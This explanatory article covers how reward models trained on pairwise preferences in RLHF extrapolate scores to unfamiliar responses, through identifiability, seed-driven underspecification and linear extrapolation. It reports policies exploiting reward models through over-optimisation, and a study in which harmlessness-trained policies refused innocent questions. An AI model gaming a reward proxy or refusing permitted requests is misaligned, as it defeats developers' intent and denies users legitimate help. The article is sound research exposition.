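# How reward models trained on pairwise preferences score responses unlike their training data

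## What does a reward model learn from pairs of responses?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards the answers people like. For many requests, such as a poem or a letter of condolence, no program can check whether the answer is right, and people are far too slow to score every response that a training run produces. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train the reward model on them, and then use it to score the responses.

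*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. Second, they sample pairs of responses from this initial model, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and train the reward model on those choices. Third, they train the initial model further, using reinforcement learning, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The model trained in this third step is called the policy.

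Nearly everyone trains reward models on comparisons rather than scores for single responses. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Some labelling schemes record how strong the preference was (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale), but developers generally reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which erases the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. Meta included preference strength in the training loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The labels often come from a prompted language model instead of a person.

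### From a choice to a score

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The initial model generates two responses, one recommending blotting and cold water and the other recommending a hot wash. A labeller picks the first. The training data now include the prompt, both responses and the labeller's choice.

To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form that reward models use: write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, and divide top and bottom by the first exponential. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ this gives

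P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the reward model currently gives the cold-water answer 1.2 and the hot-wash answer 0.2, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, a predicted 73% chance that a labeller prefers cold water. (Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would yield the same 73%, because only the difference enters.)

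Training compares this prediction with the labeller's choice. If r_w is the winner's score and r_l is the loser's, the loss on one pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l). In the example the loss is 0.31, and it would have been 1.31 if the labeller had picked the hot wash. *OR Else* (2026) notes that two equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the winner's lead grows. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. A pair pushes its two scores apart more strongly when the label was more surprising. The push is proportional to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), which is 0.27 in the example and under 0.01 once the winner leads by five points.

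The network that computes r is usually a language model with a different last layer. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one, called the hidden state. Its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with a scalar head, which computes the score w·h + b, where h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour this way from open Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, training the whole network along with the head. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, so one number represents the entire response. The formula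 w·h + b doesn't limit how large that number can get.

The dependence on h matters because reward models are trained on few comparisons per response. The Bradley–Terry model works well when a few contestants meet many times. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a public chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically takes part in one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models instead learn a function from features of the text to a score, and the same features recur across thousands of responses. This also lets them score a response that has never been compared with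 another. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team from its line-up and funding before it has played. The accuracy of such a prediction depends on how closely the features are linked to the results.

### Optimising against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. With n = 16, Yuan and colleagues raised the average rating on their own test of social situations from 3.60 for a randomly chosen response to 3.92, on a scale from 1 to 5.

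Policy training goes further, since it changes the language model itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a charge for straying from a reference model, which is normally the initial model. With π for the policy's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

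r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets its weight. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the ideal solution makes π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Training only approximates this in practice, but the formula is useful for intuition. In the shirt example, the one-point lead multiplies the odds of the cold-water answer against the hot-wash answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

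Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of 1,000 samples, the divergence is about 5.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Researchers can use the formula to plot best-of-n and policy training on the same axis, though the same divergence can produce quite different amounts of improvement in the two cases.

### Checking the scores

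Developers usually test a reward model by its held-out pairwise accuracy. They set some comparisons aside before training and then count how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100%, because labellers disagree with one another and with themselves. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) produced artificial labels with Bradley–Terry noise, and 33.6% of them were the reverse of the noiseless labels. A reward model that ranked every pair perfectly would have agreed with only about two thirds of the noisy labels. Public benchmarks use a similar test with curated cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists 93.7 on RewardBench for its model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 78.2 on the harder second version. Lambert calls this sort of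 accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately want a good policy and the reward model is itself a stand-in for human judgement.

Measuring the policy's quality directly would mean asking people to judge fresh responses at every stage of training, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or by policy training, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. Because reward model scores have no natural zero, after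 the experiments they shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which made the scores comparable across models. The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The proxies are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n runs up to n = 8,192. In both experiments, "true quality" means the score given by another neural network. That network also learned from finite data, so there is no special reason to trust its scores for very strange text. If the gold model and the proxy err in the same direction, the experiment will not reveal the error. The design does provide a known gold score for every response, including responses that no labeller would ever have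 seen.

### Which responses the data cover

The support of the preference data is, strictly, the set of all responses that the data-collecting models could produce with positive probability. This set is not a useful boundary for language models because it contains practically every text. At each step, a language model turns its raw outputs into probabilities with a softmax, a function whose values are always above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Even a page of semicolons is within the strict support of the answers to the wine-stain question. Ackermann and colleagues rely on these nonzero probabilities for their method, while *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) treats them as a problem because every malformed string of tokens gets some probability. Developers can make some probabilities exactly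 zero by sampling only from the likelier tokens at each step.

Low probability alone does not identify unusual responses either. If each token in an ordinary 200-token answer had a probability of one half, the exact text had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, defines effective support as the set of points whose probability is at least some fixed fraction of the most probable point's. Applied to text, a rule like that could exclude most long answers, since a short stock reply can be far more probable than any particular long one.

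It works better to count kinds of response, such as all answers that restate the question three times. Effective support then means the responses common enough to appear in the finite dataset, or close to something in it, and an out-of-distribution response is one that falls outside. How close two responses are depends on which features the network uses, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 responses. A kind of response with a probability of one in a thousand should appear about 200 times, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 about twice, with a 14% chance that it never appears. For a kind with a probability of one in a billion, the expected count is 0.0002, so roughly one such dataset in 5,000 would contain even a single example. With ten times as many comparisons, that would rise only to about one in 500.

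This matters because the policy produces responses that people never compared. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, is an example of current practice. Its last stage uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, but not the dataset's responses or preference labels. The policy writes its own responses, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model supplies every reward. This stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing test, judged by a language model, from 38.6% to 53.0%. The developers placed it last to limit how long the policy trains against a reward it could exploit, and they warn that a higher reward does not always mean a better response.

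*Ultra-DPO* (2026) observes that as the policy moves away from the reference model, more of the responses it submits for scoring lie outside the reward model's training support. Best-of-n limits this because it can only pick from what the initial model produces, and 8,192 samples will almost never include a one-in-a-billion response. Policy training has no such limit. Suppose a kind of response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model but scores ten points above everything else. With β = 0.5, the exponential in Zhao's formula multiplies its weight by about 485 million, so the ideal policy would produce it about a third of the time. The 100,000 comparisons almost certainly include no responses of this kind, so the reward model would have extrapolated those ten points from other responses.

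## Why do comparisons leave the score of an unfamiliar response undetermined?

A reward model could score that one-in-a-billion response ten points above everything else, or ten points below, with the same training loss. In statistical terms, the comparisons do not identify the score, because even an unlimited supply of the same kind of comparisons would leave more than one possible value for it. Many reward functions therefore fit the data equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls these functions the feasible set, and training returns one of them.

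### The arbitrary zero

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding any number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response changes neither the predictions nor the loss. For example, a developer could add 100 to the score of every answer to a question about wine stains and subtract 40 from the score of every answer to a question about tax law. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as a set of Bradley–Terry models, one for each prompt, connected only by the network's shared parameters.

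Statisticians who rank sports teams have the same problem, and by convention they usually either set one item's score to zero or make all the scores add up to zero (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed something similar to combine the scores of several reward models, because the median of five scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They added a small penalty on the square of the summed scores in each training pair, (r_w + r_l)², which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

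The offset c(x) is mostly harmless in policy training. The usual algorithms sample responses and average r(x, y)∇log π(y | x), where ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes y more probable. Adding c(x) to the reward adds c(x) times the average of ∇log π(y | x), which is zero because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. In Zhao's formula for the ideal policy, the offset multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities. Best-of-n picks the same response with or without the offset. A large offset can make the gradient estimates noisier, and developers commonly subtract a baseline to limit this.

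The comparisons leave more than c(x) undetermined, so the identification problem can affect the policy. If c(x) were all they left open, the problem would be harmless, because c(x) cancels before it reaches the policy.

### Responses that no chain of comparisons connects

Suppose the reward model is just a table with a separate score for each of four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D. Many labellers compare A with B, and A wins 73% of the time. Many others compare C with D, and C wins 88% of the time. Nobody compares A or B with C or D. A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% win rate and a two-point lead to 88%, so the scores A = 1, B = 0, C = 2 + k and D = k fit the data equally well for every value of k.

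| k | A | B | C | D | Implied chance that C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 2% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 73% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 10 | over 99.99% |

C may be worse than A even though C won 88% of its comparisons with D and A won only 73% of its comparisons with B, because D may be a very bad answer. Another million labels on the same two pairs would measure these percentages more precisely but would not help determine k, the unknown constant in the scores of C and D. Comparing A with C would determine it. If labellers split evenly between them, then 2 + k = 1, so k is −1.

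Ford gave the general condition in 1957. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, states that for any division of the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from every item to every other. Once a convention has fixed the zero, the best-fitting scores are finite and unique if and only if this condition holds. Ford worked with the positive strengths p, and Wu and colleagues prove the same result for the logarithms of p, which are the scores that reward models use.

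Data can violate the condition in two ways. If no comparison pairs a response from one group with a response from the other, there is no basis for rating one group against the other, as with k. If there are such comparisons but the same group wins all of them, doubling the strength of every response in that group, which adds log 2 (about 0.69) to each of their scores, always improves the fit, so no finite set of scores fits best.

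Preference datasets violate this condition in both ways. A response typically takes part in only one comparison, so 100,000 comparisons produce 100,000 separate pairs, with nothing linking one pair's scores to another's. Each pair also has only one label, so the winner has never lost. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out that fitting such labels without regularisation could push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, because a bigger lead for the winner always lowers the loss. In the example with many labellers, A's lead stayed finite, at one point, because 27% of them preferred B.

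Finer labels would not settle how the scores of two responses compare if no chain of comparisons connects them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses comparisons that record how strongly one trajectory (a sequence of an agent's states and actions) beats another, but its uniqueness result covers only trajectories linked by such a chain.

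Unlike c(x), the number k does not cancel, because it changes the scores of some responses to a prompt but not others. Suppose the reference model produces A and B 49.9% of the time each, and C and D 0.1% of the time each. With β = 1, Zhao's formula implies that C and D together make up 0.003% of the ideal policy's responses if k is −5, 0.45% if k is 0, and 99% if k is 10. The comparisons fit all three policies equally well.

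Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since methods such as best-of-n choose the same response under any increasing transformation of the scores. (The same is not true of policy training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores matters.) But even the order depends on k, since A ranks above C when k is −5 and below it when k is 0.

### How far shared features help

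A real reward model applies the same function to every response, so shared features connect even groups of responses that were never compared with each other. Suppose the score is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ is a list of the response's measurable features and w is the list of weights. The model's prediction for a comparison then depends only on w·(φ_w − φ_l), the weighted difference between the winner's features and the loser's.

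The model can't learn from comparisons how to weight anything that never differs within a pair. Let v be a direction in feature space, meaning some combination of features, along which the two responses in every pair are equal. Adding any multiple of v to w leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged but changes the score of any new response that differs along v.

Such directions can arise when a feature never occurs in the data, such as restating the question three times, or when it occurs only in pairs where both responses have it. *ResponseRank* observes that if developers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, a comparison of a poem with a piece of code is "not grounded". A policy might still have to choose between the two when a prompt allows either.

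A subtler problem is that comparisons can't separate the effects of features that always change together. If the preferred answer in every pair has one more caveat and is one sentence longer, weights of 1 on caveats and 0 on sentences predict the labels exactly as well as 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. Now suppose the policy writes an answer with three extra sentences and no extra caveat, a new combination of familiar features. Depending on which weights training produced, that answer gains nothing, gains three points or loses twelve.

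The labels also leave open how the score should depend on the prompt. The label on the wine-stain pair fits both a reward model that favours cold water only for wine and one that favours it for every stain, and the two score answers about cooking grease differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the gap between two responses' scores into a part set by the responses alone and a part that the prompt adds. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum of the two parts, so training can widen the gap entirely through the first, for instance by favouring longer answers whatever the question.

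In a large dataset, directions along which pairs never differ are probably rare, because a hidden state contains only a few thousand numbers and 100,000 pairs will usually include some that differ at least slightly along any given direction. Comparisons could therefore, in principle, identify every weight on a fixed set of features, but the evidence about some weights would be very thin. If a feature differs by one unit in 50,000 pairs and the labels are close to even, the standard error of its weight is about 0.009. If it differs in only two pairs, the same formula gives 1.4, and if both labels agree, the best-fitting weight is infinite. Reward model training also usually changes the hidden states, so the features are not fixed.

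The paper on agents' value systems notes, however, that if the true reward is a linear combination of known properties, relatively few comparisons are enough, in principle, to recover it for all trajectories. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn reward differences from comparisons as the data grow, under assumptions about how smooth the true reward is, but their theorem concerns average error over responses from the distribution that supplied the training pairs. Their bound on reward differences also includes the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is 4 when either response is equally likely to be preferred and about 101 when one is preferred 99% of the time, so comparisons measure large gaps poorly even between familiar responses.

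The linear result applies to unfamiliar trajectories only under the assumption that the reward has the same form everywhere. A developer could extrapolate with confidence if they knew the right features and knew that their effects stayed linear at any distance from the data, but nobody has a list of such features for conversation.

### Where the unconstrained part of the score comes from

The network still outputs a number for every text, so something other than the comparisons must determine part of it. In the weighted-sum case with plain gradient descent, the initial value of w determines that part. Each step adds to w a multiple of φ_w − φ_l for each pair it uses. None of these differences has a component along v, so the component of w along v keeps its initial value throughout training.

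The last layer of a reward model starts with random weights. Hong and colleagues give the standard method, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the length of the hidden state. With H = 2,048, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so a response whose hidden state lies 100 units away from the familiar ones along v would typically gain or lose a couple of points because of the random seed. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation that steadily shrinks all weights, would pull the weights' component along v towards zero. That makes the score less erratic, but a weight of zero still assumes that the feature is irrelevant. The popular Adam optimiser rescales each coordinate separately and can also move the weights along v without any evidence about v.

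In a full network, the parameters used to score stain-removal advice are also used to score sonnets, so training on one changes the scores of the other. How they change depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This bias often helps. If response a scores above b, and c resembles b, a smooth function will tend to score a above c too. *ResponseRank* attributes much of what ordinary reward models learn about the strength of preferences to this smoothness. In its experiments on synthetic data, standard Bradley–Terry training recovered the sizes of the true gaps between responses significantly better than chance, even though the labels only recorded which response won.

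The effect of inductive bias is easier to see in arithmetic, where the right answers are known. Researchers train a network on part of the table for addition modulo a prime number, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The network can fit the training cells by memorising them or by learning the rule, and both solutions have the same training loss. In some runs, it memorises first and finds the rule only much later. Zhao attributes the outcome to initialisation, architecture, weight decay and the share of the table used for training. Researchers can tell which solution the network reached by testing it on the missing cells. Testing a reward model this way would require human judgements of responses that are missing from its data.

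### Same comparisons, different scores

If comparisons leave the scores of unfamiliar responses undetermined, reward models trained on the same data from different starting points should agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Researchers call this pattern underspecification, and Eisenstein and colleagues gave an early demonstration of it in reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

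Reward models trained from different random seeds had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness in dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Differences appeared when one model was used to optimise summaries by choosing the best of up to 64. Models from a different pretraining seed gave its choice a significantly lower score than it did, while models from the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the choice too. The gap between the two groups did not disappear in larger models.

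Two models with different pretraining seeds also picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a tiny difference in scores can change the winner among 16 similar texts, but an arbitrary zero for each prompt cannot explain it. The most relevant result comes from policy training on the Reddit task. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Some of the fall may have happened because the policy's summaries became more alike and so harder to rank, but that would not explain why the pretraining seed made such a difference. The seed's effect would make sense if the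 pretrained network supplies the features that determine how the reward model extrapolates.

Later work also supports this, with varying strength. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on the same data and the same frozen copy of Gemma, a small Google model. The variance of the ten heads' scores for the same good response averaged more than 4, so a score was typically about two points from the heads' mean. However, these were raw scores of single responses, and each head's zero point is arbitrary, which could account for much of the spread. The score gap between a good and a bad response to the same prompt would have been a better measure.

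Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, avoided this difficulty by comparing rankings. They had noticed that two public reward models, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, ranked different one-word answers first when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever. The model built from Gemma ranked "Love" first, and the one built from Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" first. To test the effect of the starting model, they trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 with identical data and settings, then had them score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed during the first third of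 training and then stopped narrowing.

The original language models already had the same leanings in the probabilities they gave these words, so the leanings very likely come from pretraining. Training on around 100,000 comparisons made the difference between Llama and Gemma small, but reward models that started from Qwen still differed from both. One-word answers to such questions are presumably rare in the training data, which would let the base model's leanings persist. The training method may have contributed too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and learns a compact correction to them, and training the whole network might have erased more of these leanings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a milder effect of the same kind. Reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the researchers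 group them by training data.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows how two reward models can disagree about a finished policy's responses. Policies that put heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used to train them gave these refusals positive scores, while a second reward model gave them negative scores. The difference in sign means little on its own, because each model's zero is arbitrary and the two may have learned from different data, but the first model's scores had still favored refusing during training.

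### What ratings of single responses would settle

Some of these gaps exist only because the labels are comparisons. If people rated A, B, C and D from 1 to 10, the ratings would fix the zero and determine k, even if nobody compared A with C. They would also limit how large the scores could grow, because a model that predicts 12 for a response rated 7 incurs a loss for the difference. With a single Bradley–Terry label, the loss always falls as the winner's lead grows.

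*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, to allow for disagreement among people. Comparisons alone cannot determine r or s uniquely, so the paper adds absolute information about each response, namely the probability that its quality exceeds a threshold τ₁ and the probability that it exceeds a second threshold τ₂. Under a normal distribution, these probabilities are Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and Φ((r − τ₂)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These two equations are enough to determine r and s. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and the probabilities are 84% and 50%, r and s are both about 1.

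The result holds, in the paper's words, "on the support of the prompt–response distribution". Ratings of single responses fix the zero point of the reward scale, so Eisenstein and colleagues are right in that respect when they write that reward models trained on such labels "are not underdetermined". But ratings, like comparisons, constrain a network only at the texts people have judged and, through its inductive bias, at similar texts. If nobody has rated anything like a page of semicolons, a model trained on ratings also has to extrapolate the page's score.

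## What makes scores grow along a mildly predictive feature?

A policy can leave the training data by producing far more of a familiar feature than any labeller saw. The comparisons give such a feature a weight, so its effect on the score isn't set by the random seed. But the comparisons only support that weight over the range in the data. The score can become large because the reward model applies the weight to amounts nobody judged, and because training can also enlarge the weight itself.

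### A small bonus, extended too far

Let z be the number of reassuring phrases in a response, such as "don't worry" or "this is easy to fix". In the training data, z runs from 0 to 3, and all combinations of counts are equally common. Suppose z phrases are worth 0.25z − 0.02z² to readers, all else being equal, measured on the same scale as Bradley–Terry scores. The first phrase adds 0.23 and the third adds 0.15. The value peaks at about six phrases, and every phrase after that makes the response worse.

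A linear reward model gives every phrase the same bonus. For two responses with z₁ and z₂ phrases, the true difference in value is

(z₁ − z₂)(0.25 − 0.02(z₁ + z₂)).

The sum z₁ + z₂ averages 3, so the best-fitting bonus is about 0.25 − 0.06, or 0.19. The model therefore predicts that a response with one extra phrase wins 55% of the time, which is about right for the responses in the data.

| Reassuring phrases | Value to readers | Score from the linear model |
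|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 2.28 |
| 25 | −6.25 | 4.75 |
| 50 | −37.5 | 9.5 |

Within the data the two columns never differ by more than 0.04. At 50 phrases they differ by 47 points.

The problem starts well before 50 phrases. If people would choose one answer over another 90% of the time, the preferred answer's value is higher by log 9, or about 2.20. Twelve reassuring phrases add 2.28 to the reward model's score but only 0.12 to the answer's value to readers. So an answer that people would reject 90% of the time on its substance scores higher than its rival once it contains 12 of these phrases.

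Learning the true curve instead of a straight line would lower the average training loss by only about 0.0001, from about 0.68. A developer who suspected a curve and added a z² term would need about 20,000 comparisons before the estimated curvature was typically two standard errors from zero.

More comparisons of the same kind make the linear model more certain without making it more accurate. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error of the slope is 0.004, which implies a standard error of only 0.2 for the score at 50 phrases, although the actual error there is 47. If the developer fitted a quadratic to the same comparisons, the estimate at 50 phrases would be centred on −37.5 with a standard error of about 10, close enough to get the sign right. But the data don't show that a quadratic is the right formula. If the value of reassurance followed the same curve up to three phrases and then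 stayed at 0.57, the labels would look the same, and the quadratic's estimate of −37.5 would also be badly wrong.

A more flexible model doesn't solve this. Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) and so make the whole network a function of straight pieces. Three of these units are enough to compute

0.23z − 0.04 max(0, z − 1) − 0.04 max(0, z − 2),

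which matches readers' true values exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3 phrases. After its last bend at z = 2, though, it keeps rising by 0.15 per phrase, and it gives a response with 50 phrases a score of 7.62.

Zhao recommends reading the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and the bonus of 0.19 is one such approximation. He also notes that developers can take rejected responses from the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator or human writers, and that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. In the example, the training data had no responses with 20 phrases, so the model could not learn that they are bad.

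The labellers in this example do like a little reassurance, but the same slope could appear if they only picked the reassuring answer out of habit when they weren't reading closely. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies labellers of this kind and shows when Bradley–Terry scores can represent their choices exactly. The condition is that the log-odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons: if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. A constant preference for a familiar format meets this condition. A developer who checked the labels for contradictions would therefore find none, even though the fitted scores reverse careful readers' ranking whenever the format bonus exceeds the difference in quality.

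Real reward models compute a hidden state from the text rather than receiving z as an input. Their attention layers take weighted averages over earlier tokens, so a fiftieth reassuring phrase may change the hidden state much less than the third did. The linear model shows that a good fit inside the training range can coexist with an enormous error outside it, but we can't use it to estimate how large the error is in a particular network.

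### When training keeps enlarging the weights

In the example, the bonus settles at 0.19 because about 45% of the labels go against the extra phrase. A larger bonus would lose more on those pairs than it gained on the others. This limit disappears if the data are separable, meaning that the model can rank every training pair correctly.

In the simplest case, a response's score is a weight w times the number of phrases it contains, and the response with one extra phrase wins every training pair. The loss on each pair is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which always falls as w grows, so no finite weight minimises it. Gradient descent raises w at the rate 1/(1 + eʷ), which is close to e⁻ʷ once w is large, so w grows roughly as the logarithm of time. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, w is about 2.2 after 10 units of time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Between 100 and 1,000 units, the loss falls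 only from 0.010 to 0.001, while the score of a response with 50 phrases rises from about 228 to about 345.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the shrinking gradient as a kind of hard-example mining, since pairs the model already ranks confidently contribute little to training. But their contribution never reaches zero, and on separable data all the contributions push the model in at least one common direction.

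Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general version for linear models with any number of weights. Their argument that no finite minimum exists is short. Take any weight vector that ranks all the pairs correctly. Every pair's push on the weights has a positive component along that vector, so the pushes can't cancel out, and training never reaches a point where it would stop. They then show that the weights behave as

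w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every winner a lead of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t. A reward model's last layer fits this setting if the hidden states stay fixed, because it performs logistic regression on the differences between them.

The weight on reassuring phrases can grow even if those phrases don't separate the data by themselves. Other features might account for most of the separation, but if ŵ gives z any positive weight, that weight grows along with the rest. If all the weights triple, the bonus per phrase goes from 0.19 to 0.57, and the total bonus for a response with 50 phrases goes from 9.5 to 28.5. The only visible effect on the training pairs is that the model makes the same rankings with more confidence.

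Only features that varied within the training pairs can gain weight this way, because plain gradient descent leaves the other weights at their initial values. A feature that labellers saw in small amounts can therefore end up with a far larger weight than one they never saw.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make a related point about a single pair of responses in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If people always prefer y to y′, the gap between the two scores must be infinite, and the ideal policy then never produces y′, whatever the coefficient on the KL penalty. This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and most pairs receive only one label, which is always unanimous.

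The logistic scale contributes to the problem even without unanimous labels. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 67% adds about 0.7 to its score lead, and raising it from 98% to 99% adds about the same amount, though readers would hardly notice the second change.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models' scores stay finite in practice because developers regularise the models and leave them somewhat underfitted. They think this partly explains why training with a separate reward model can be more robust than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

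It is hard to say how closely ordinary reward model training approaches the separable case. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that if there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions can label all the examples correctly. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers isn't large enough to guarantee this for 100,000 pairs. Training the whole network may come closer, because it adjusts billions of parameters, and data with one label per pair contain few direct contradictions. But developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data (one epoch), which leaves little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Weight decay also restores a finite minimum, since the penalty on larger weights eventually exceeds the remaining reduction in the loss.

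Soudry and colleagues observed the predicted growth in a deep network, though under conditions unlike those of a reward model. They trained an image classifier without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm (length) of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, while the training error fell from 4% to zero. The error on validation images also fell, from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network made its remaining mistakes with much more confidence.

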